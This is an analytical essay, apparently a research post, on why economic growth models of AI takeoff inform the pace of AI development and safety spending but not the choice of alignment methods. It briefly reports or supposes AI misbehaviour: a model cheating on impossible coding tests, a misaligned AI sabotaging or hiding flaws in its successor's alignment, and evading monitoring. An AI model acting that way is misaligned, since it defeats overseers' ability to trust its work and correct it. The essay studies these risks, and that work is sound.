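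Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and finishes a new generation of AI every year. The researchers can spend 1,200 researcher-months on each generation. If automated research cuts the interval to two months, they have only 200. To keep the same effort per generation, AI systems would have to supply the other 1,000, the work of 500 researchers over two months.

But this treats two months of work by 600 researchers as equivalent to a year of work by 100, and the idea production function suggests that the two months would produce less. To learn as much in two months as it used to learn in twelve, the company must make safety progress six times as fast. With λ = 0.5, this takes 36 times the research effort, so AI would have to do the work of 3,500 extra researchers instead of 500. Some evidence, such as how people misuse a model after months of access, also takes time to appear however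 many researchers there are. So labor is a better measure of preparation than calendar time, but probably still too optimistic.

### Research that takes years to pay off

Some foundational alignment research could take many years to produce anything usable. Shah and colleagues accept that it might eventually make AI safer than the measures they focus on, but leave it out of their plan because it may not be ready in time.

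This choice depends heavily on forecasts. Suppose one project would be ready within a year and remove 10% of the risk, while another would take six years and remove 40%. The slower project is better only if the chance of having six years is more than 25%. A slow takeoff makes the slower project more attractive, because researchers might still finish it after AI reaches human level but before AI becomes too powerful to control.

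People who study these forecasts closely disagree enough that they would choose different projects. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would favor the slower project. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests that the median for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, which probably makes the faster project the better choice.

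Jurkovic goes further, arguing that the most promising technical work for people outside the AI companies is to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies use their computing power, and to collect evidence of danger. This work would help prepare for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment, especially of the first AI systems that do research, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. Jurkovic thus treats a forecast of the pace of AI as a reason for many technical researchers to work on something other than alignment, but the forecast is based mainly on METR's report about Anthropic and only indirectly on growth economics.

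Short timelines are a poor reason to abandon all slow projects. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it can't be finished in time for crucial events in 2027, but also if it fails when those events come later. With this much uncertainty, it makes sense to keep funding some six-year projects.

### Having AI do the alignment research

If AI can compress years of capability research into months, perhaps it can do the same for alignment research. A six-year alignment project might then take one year. This is the most important way takeoff forecasts and alignment plans affect each other, because the acceleration that makes alignment urgent would also supply the labor to work on it.

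Shah and colleagues call their version bootstrapping. Researchers align one generation of AI, which then helps align the next and eventually does this better than people could. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will ultimately have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety, although building an AI safety researcher isn't the plan's main aim. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 25 outputs in a category called "Make AI solve it", on methods such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

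Bootstrapping, in which each AI system helps align its successor, only works if the first AI systems doing the research are trustworthy. Google DeepMind's plan uses monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defense against systems that turn out to be misaligned. These measures may stop such a system from doing severe harm, but they don't make it try its best to align its successor. A misaligned AI could also quietly sabotage this work, and novel research is hard for people to check.

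The takeoff models leave this problem out, since they count a unit of AI research labor as equally useful whatever the AI's goals are. This simplification is reasonable for capabilities research, because if an AI proposes a faster training method, the company can test it by running it. An AI's argument that its successor is safe may be much harder to test. AI labor could therefore speed up capabilities research far more than alignment research, even if the same systems do both.

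People disagree about whether bootstrapping would be fast enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from being able to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research. He thinks a very low risk requires many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. Lifland co-wrote one of the most detailed takeoff models, so he is unlikely to underestimate how much AI can speed up research.

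### Safety research as idea production

In principle, researchers could write an idea production function for alignment, with its own λ and β, and compare it with the one for AI capabilities. If alignment ideas get harder to find much faster than capability ideas, alignment will tend to fall behind even when both fields get the same amount of AI labor. If alignment ideas get harder to find more slowly, automation might help alignment more than capabilities.

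Few people have tried anything like this. Jones represents the productivity of all safety work with one guessed number, ξ. Gan's 2026 model comes closer because its safety knowledge builds up over time. Its diminishing returns correspond to a λ of about one third, so the company that needs to make safety progress six times as fast would need more than 200 times the research effort instead of 36 times.

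Gan's main version also implicitly applies Romer's assumption that β is zero to safety research, because with constant effort, each halving of the danger takes as long as the one before. If each halving took 20% longer than the last, Gan's company would need about 28 of its 30 months to make the final AI acceptably safe, instead of 17.

There is no good evidence about which assumption is right. In the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, β was usually above zero, so Gan's main version may be too hopeful. But alignment is a young field, and one new idea might make many later ones easier. To measure β, researchers would need a safety score that is comparable across very different systems and over several years. Until they have one, they can use such models to work out what a plan requires of safety research, but not to tell whether the research can achieve it.

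### Tests for AI that automates AI research

Alignment teams and takeoff forecasters come closest to studying the same thing when they measure how much AI research AI can do. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. They revise these frameworks often. The table gives the AI research thresholds from the 2025 versions.

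| Company | Lower or alternative threshold | Faster or more complete automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant would | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or for several months produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI progress in one year matches two years at the average pace of 2018–2024 |
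| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds are closely related to the quantities in takeoff models. Some concern how much human labor AI can replace, like the f in the condition for explosive growth. Others concern how much faster AI progress has become, which Forethought and the AI Futures Project try to predict. Shah and colleagues also single out expert-level AI research because it could lead to AI that improves itself.

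These thresholds are awkward to apply because baselines differ. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 2025 threshold, because METR used a much more recent baseline than 2018–2024. A company can also cross one threshold long before another. An AI might do everything an entry-level researcher does without doubling the pace of progress, because experiments still take time and someone still has to choose them.

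Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that a higher level on the company's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He warns against taking the measurements as a sign that an intelligence explosion is near. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

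Narayanan's main argument is about bottlenecks. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with work that is essential but hard to define. He also suspects that researchers who all use the same few AI models will come up with similar ideas, which would mean a low λ in the idea production function. He accepts that AI may overcome its current weaknesses in creativity and judgment but thinks these other limits would remain.

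These tests are part of AI safety, but they measure capability, not alignment. Two AI systems could each halve the time it takes to develop the next generation, and so cross the same threshold, even if one faithfully follows its developers' intentions and the other hides flaws in its successor that will later let the successor ignore instructions. The tests can show a company when it urgently needs good alignment methods, but researchers need other tests to find out whether it has them, such as giving an AI a chance to sabotage a research project when it thinks nobody is watching.

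The measurements still matter for control. Narayanan sees the remaining human work as a safeguard because it gives people chances to notice problems and step in. He thinks this safeguard could fail in a fully automated loop, where AI builds its successor without people, and that regulators should pay more attention to that loop than to the amount of computing power used for training.

### Christiano's forecast and the call to pause

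Eight years after defining slow takeoff, Christiano thought a very fast one might be close. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

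Christiano's main short-term worry was the feedback loop in the takeoff models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that automation could rapidly increase "the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D". The passage links to Forethought's analysis of a software explosion. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano explained his change of view by citing recent events, namely hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and METR's report. Growth theory helps explain why automated research is dangerous, but the forecast of when it might happen came from observing what AI could do.

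Christiano's main recommendation was to pause work on better training algorithms immediately, largely for security reasons. If a company builds a dangerous system and then slows down to make it safe, a rival who has stolen the system or its methods can keep going. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of their algorithmic work. He thought fixing this would take at least several months and possibly a year.

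Algorithms, like other ideas, are nonrival, so a competitor can use stolen copies at full speed while the company they were stolen from slows down. Pausing algorithmic research would also stop the part of AI progress that drives a software explosion, while leaving companies free to use their chips for other things. Christiano acknowledged that few people shared his view, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

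The forecast had much less effect on what he thought alignment researchers should try. By Patel's account, Christiano expects that better ways of grading AI systems, and of stopping them from cheating to get good grades, will help for the next few generations. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause would give people more time to prepare for this, but it wouldn't show which method will work.

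Erdil and Kokotajlo debate the same two issues separately. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They also disagree about how such systems would treat people, and whether the fairly good behavior of current AI is evidence about this. A better estimate of r could narrow the first disagreement, but not the second.

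## Why the models inform pace and spending but not alignment methods

Google DeepMind's safety team used Jones's equation to work out the condition for a software explosion, then planned safety methods that don't use the equation. Ignorance of growth economics can't explain the omission. At least five other explanations are plausible, and each would lead us to expect something different in the record.

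| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it were right |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the models corresponds to a training method | More detailed growth models still offer no advice on methods |
| The models concern when, how fast and how much, but researchers have to choose among techniques | Alignment teams use the models for planning and not for choosing techniques |
| Nobody can measure alignment well enough | Growth-style estimates appear wherever safety work has measurable results |
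| Economists and alignment researchers differ in training, employers and incentives | Alignment research neglects other branches of economics as well |
| Experts dispute the parameters | Forecasters and funders, who face the same disputes, avoid the models too |

### One number for all of alignment

The 2026 condition for explosive growth depends on the shares of tasks that are automated, a β for each kind of research, and capital's share of income. A better way to train honest AI systems would change none of these unless it also made AI more capable. The models of existential risk include alignment, but only through guessed numbers such as δ and ξ. Jones's spending model does not distinguish between money spent on studying an AI's internal workings and money spent on protecting it from theft.

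A newer model is more detailed but doesn't change this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds on Gan's model of limits on risk and delay, and examines whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during an 18-month takeoff, safety's share of computing power can rise from 5% to almost 15%. Using more of that share early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. As in Gan's companion paper, these risk estimates come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

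Whether computing power should be taken from customers or from capability research depends largely on what share of the total customers could use once development is finished. If they could use more than 63.5%, slowing development would harm them a lot, so taking computing power from them now does less harm. Below that, capability research should give some up too. The threshold rises if research already takes a very large share, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that capability research should give up computing power.

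Gan also tried 13 versions of how safety research might work, which differ, for example, in how productive it is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger AI. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make AI more capable, a company that fixed its split in advance ended up with a risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if it had known which version was true and chosen among the same splits. That is reassuring for regulators who have to write rules now. But if the best split hardly depends on how safety research works, alignment researchers can't use it to decide which kind of safety research to do.

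### Two methods and one budget

Adding a variable for each technique would help only if someone knew what each technique achieves. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a company has $100 million to spend on alignment and faces two dangers. Its AI may have hidden goals, or people may approve dangerous work because they can't check it. Research on the AI's internal workings reduces only the first danger, and research on oversight reduces only the second. Every $20 million spent on either kind of research halves the danger it addresses. If the company spends nothing, the total risk is 10%.

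| Spending on internal workings / oversight | Remaining risk if hidden goals cause 8 of the 10 points | Remaining risk if unchecked work causes 8 of the 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million / $30 million | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| $50 million / $50 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| $30 million / $70 million | 3.0% | 1.4% |

The best split is 70/30 if hidden goals are the larger danger and 30/70 if unchecked work is. At either split, the last dollar spent on each method removes the same amount of risk, so moving money from one to the other would increase the total risk.

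A model with one total for spending gives the same results for both cases, because each budget has the same lowest achievable risk in both. That risk is 10% with no spending and 1.4% with $100 million. Jones's formula would therefore give the same budget for both cases. But a company that spends $100 million and reverses the split is left with a 3.0% risk, which it could have reached with about $57 million split correctly, so it wastes about $43 million.

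The pace of AI affects the best split. If a fast takeoff leaves time to spend only $50 million, the best split in the first case moves from 70/30 to 90/10, because the company has to address the larger danger first. But the company can work this out only if it already knows what each method achieves, and no takeoff forecast includes that information.

Real methods also overlap in what they miss. If two safety tests each catch 90% of dangerous systems and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of dangerous systems get past both. If they miss the same systems, 10% get past and the second test adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail, to see how often several would fail together. This comparison bears much more directly on an alignment researcher's decisions than an estimate of r does.

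This difference between the questions fits the record well, since Google DeepMind used growth economics only for planning.

### What alignment researchers can't measure

Epoch AI could estimate r for computer vision because it had data on both research effort and results. Alignment researchers have some data on effort. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Figures from inside companies are rougher. Anthropic estimates that safety gets about 6% of its research compute, based on approximate labels for a single week. Gan uses this estimate to check the model's 5%.

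Results are harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether an AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results mean for the real danger.

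If an AI gives dishonest answers in 4% of tests before a new kind of training and 1% afterward, it may have become dishonest only a quarter as often. Or it may have learned to be honest only on the sort of question that evaluators ask, in which case the danger hasn't changed. Companies can overestimate capabilities in the same way, but customers soon notice when a product doesn't work. An AI that is less aligned than it seems could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds out.

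According to Bowkis and colleagues, dividing resources between research directions is one of the tasks that people judge badly and can't easily check. So even experienced alignment researchers may be bad at guessing the numbers needed for the two-method example.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless collected such guesses from 53 experts, who rated areas from a list of 105 on two questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions were whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the average answers gave each area a score out of 25. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, but only three or four people rated it. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7, with nine people rating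 it. Only about a tenth of the 515 researchers invited took part, and the average area got about five assessments.

The survey is useful as a rough ranking, but it can't be used to set a budget, because an area that scores 20 doesn't necessarily remove twice as much risk per dollar as one that scores 10.

Economists have started to use measurable safety results where they exist. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies how competition affects safety investment, using a model in which developers can make accidents rarer, for example by collecting more data. It bases the cost of doing so on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data or size increases. If ten times as much data halves the errors, each further halving needs ten times as much data as the last, so returns diminish. The approach should work for common errors, but nobody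 has a scaling law for loss of control.

Missing data is therefore an obstacle, but better data alone would not make the existing models useful for choosing methods. With a perfect score for alignment as a whole, economists could estimate a β for alignment. In the two-method example, they would learn only the total curve, which is the same in both cases. They would still need separate results for each method and each danger.

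### Training, journals and jobs

Economists who work on AI risk describe serious professional obstacles. The growth economist Growiec calls publishing papers on transformative AI "a nightmare" and complains that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups" and journal editors avoid risks. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists entering the field, warns that models of extinction may be hard to publish because economists like to study trade-offs, and extinction is an extreme outcome. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh was still trying to bring extinction risk "further into economists' field of vision".

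Tyler Cowen, another economist, blamed the AI safety side. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* quotes him as saying that about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced "a single model" of the danger. To support such an argument, alignment researchers are more likely to ask for an experiment than for the equations an economist expects.

There is less evidence about alignment researchers' backgrounds, and no good survey of how many have studied economics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of them technical, and found that the technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines. But the survey was about research with human subjects and drew mostly on people who attended one conference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found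 that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which suggests that the field is insular but doesn't measure its contact with economists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists as an open question how researchers' disciplines affect their problems and methods.

How researchers are selected probably matters too. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, and about 120 received offers. According to an unsigned analysis by MATS (2026), the track for experimental work scored applicants on research skills, machine learning, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. An applicant who had spent five years on growth theory would get some credit for mathematics but little for the economics.

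These obstacles may well explain why economists and alignment researchers work together so little, but not why forecasters took up growth models and alignment researchers did not. Both groups could read the same working papers and blog posts, whether or not journals accepted them.

Contract theory is a useful comparison because it describes what an agent wants and what its employer can observe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract that can't cover every situation, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner who can't undo what a misaligned AI has already done with the firm's resources. UK AISI wants more work of this kind, so at least one major alignment funder is open to economics that concerns an agent's goals.

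Still, professional differences in training and incentives probably slow the use of any economics in alignment. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored, seven years after the 2018 paper. But contract theory has got further than growth theory despite these barriers.

### Disputed parameters

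Forecasters and funders use the models even though estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, an uncertainty that could reasonably lead an alignment researcher not to rely on those estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With those values, if AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, technology improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

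Agreeing on the parameters wouldn't help much in choosing methods either. If an experiment established that r was 1.2, forecasters would learn a great deal. A researcher deciding between studying an AI's internal workings and improving oversight would learn something about the time available, but not which option removes more risk. Even the answer to Gan's question about who should pay for safety barely depends on the length of takeoff. The threshold is 63.5% for an 18-month takeoff and about 61% for one lasting 9 or 36 months.

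The disputes give researchers a reason to ignore the forecasts when choosing between quick and slow projects, but only because that choice depends on timing.

### Whether low uptake is a failure

The absence of growth economics from alignment methods may not be a mistake. A government can use an epidemiologist's forecast to estimate how soon it will need a vaccine and how many doses to buy, but the vaccine's designers don't use the forecast to choose which protein to target, and aren't expected to. Growth models may similarly help estimate how soon alignment methods will be needed and how much to spend on them, without helping researchers design them.

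AI safety organizations already divide the work this way. For autumn 2026, MATS has a "Strategy and Forecasting" track separate from its empirical and theoretical research tracks. By the same estimate that put technical researchers at 600, the number of people in non-technical AI safety work grew from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025. The field therefore has plenty of people who can follow growth economics for the technical researchers.

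People trying to recruit economists don't ask them to apply growth theory to alignment methods. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a METR researcher and former economist, wants them to study when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about it. He would welcome new growth models for these questions. The guide for economists instead sends people interested in misalignment to microeconomics, particularly UK AISI's list of problems.

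Division of labor is a good defence of most of what alignment researchers do, but a weaker one where one group depends on the other's results. Alignment researchers need forecasts to decide which slow projects to start. Economists need to know how much safety research reduces risk, and they have almost no evidence. Jones ended a July 2025 talk on the spending model by asking what evidence there is that such spending works. Only people who study alignment methods can answer that, so growth economists getting too little from alignment research may be more harmful than the reverse.

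### What a model for choosing methods would need

To guide technical work, a growth model would have to separate the kinds of failure, divide research effort by method, and estimate what more effort on each method achieves. Gan's model could in principle expand in this way. Its hazard rate is a single danger multiplied by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A version for choosing methods would have a separate danger for each kind of failure, and a separate S for each method:

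hazard rate = sum over all failures i of: dangerᵢ × e^(−(pᵢ₁S₁ + pᵢ₂S₂ + …))

S₁ is what researchers have learned from the first method, and pᵢ₁ measures how well that knowledge protects against failure i. In the invented example, research on an AI's internal workings has a positive p for hidden goals and a p of zero for unchecked work. Each S would also need its own idea production function, since easy improvements may run out sooner for one method than for another.

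With seven kinds of failure and seven methods, there are 49 values of p to estimate, plus a λ and a β for each method, and nobody has nearly enough data to estimate them all. Even these parameters don't account for methods that fail together.

Several works from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of such a model. Of these, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the most detailed breakdown of risks. Experts judged 24 risks with and without practical, cost-effective precautions. They thought the precautions would reduce the harm but leave every risk with more than a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic.

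| Work | Kinds of failure | Methods | What more effort achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | One: loss of control | One: safety research | Inferred from another group's risk judgments |
| MIT | 24 risks | One package of precautions | Experts' judgments with and without the package |
| Dung and Mai | Seven ways for techniques to fail | Seven | Not estimated |
| O'Brien and colleagues | One: severe harm | 105 research areas | Ratings of what $10 million would achieve |

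These sources can't simply be combined, because each defines failure differently. MIT's list includes inequality and environmental damage, which alignment methods would barely affect. Gan says testing the model would require data on how much particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger, not just counts of publications or completed evaluations.

Gan's model does suggest that it might be worth measuring first whether a safety method also makes AI more capable. If it does, customers lose less from it, so a regulator can justify more of it. In the main scenario, not knowing this could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Finding out would remove that excess risk, while finding out only whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. As Gan points out, this comparison is narrow and doesn't show that the productivity of safety research is unimportant.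 But researchers can probably tell whether a method improves capabilities more easily than how much existential risk it removes. Human feedback, for example, clearly improves capabilities, since it makes models more useful as well as better behaved.

A company could also start with a failure it can already count. Bowkis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. The company could randomly assign research teams to different ways of reducing this cheating, give them different budgets and measure how far the rate falls. After a few rounds, it would have a λ and a β for each method of reducing cheating on coding tasks. It would then have to judge how far those values apply to an AI that is trying to hide what it does.
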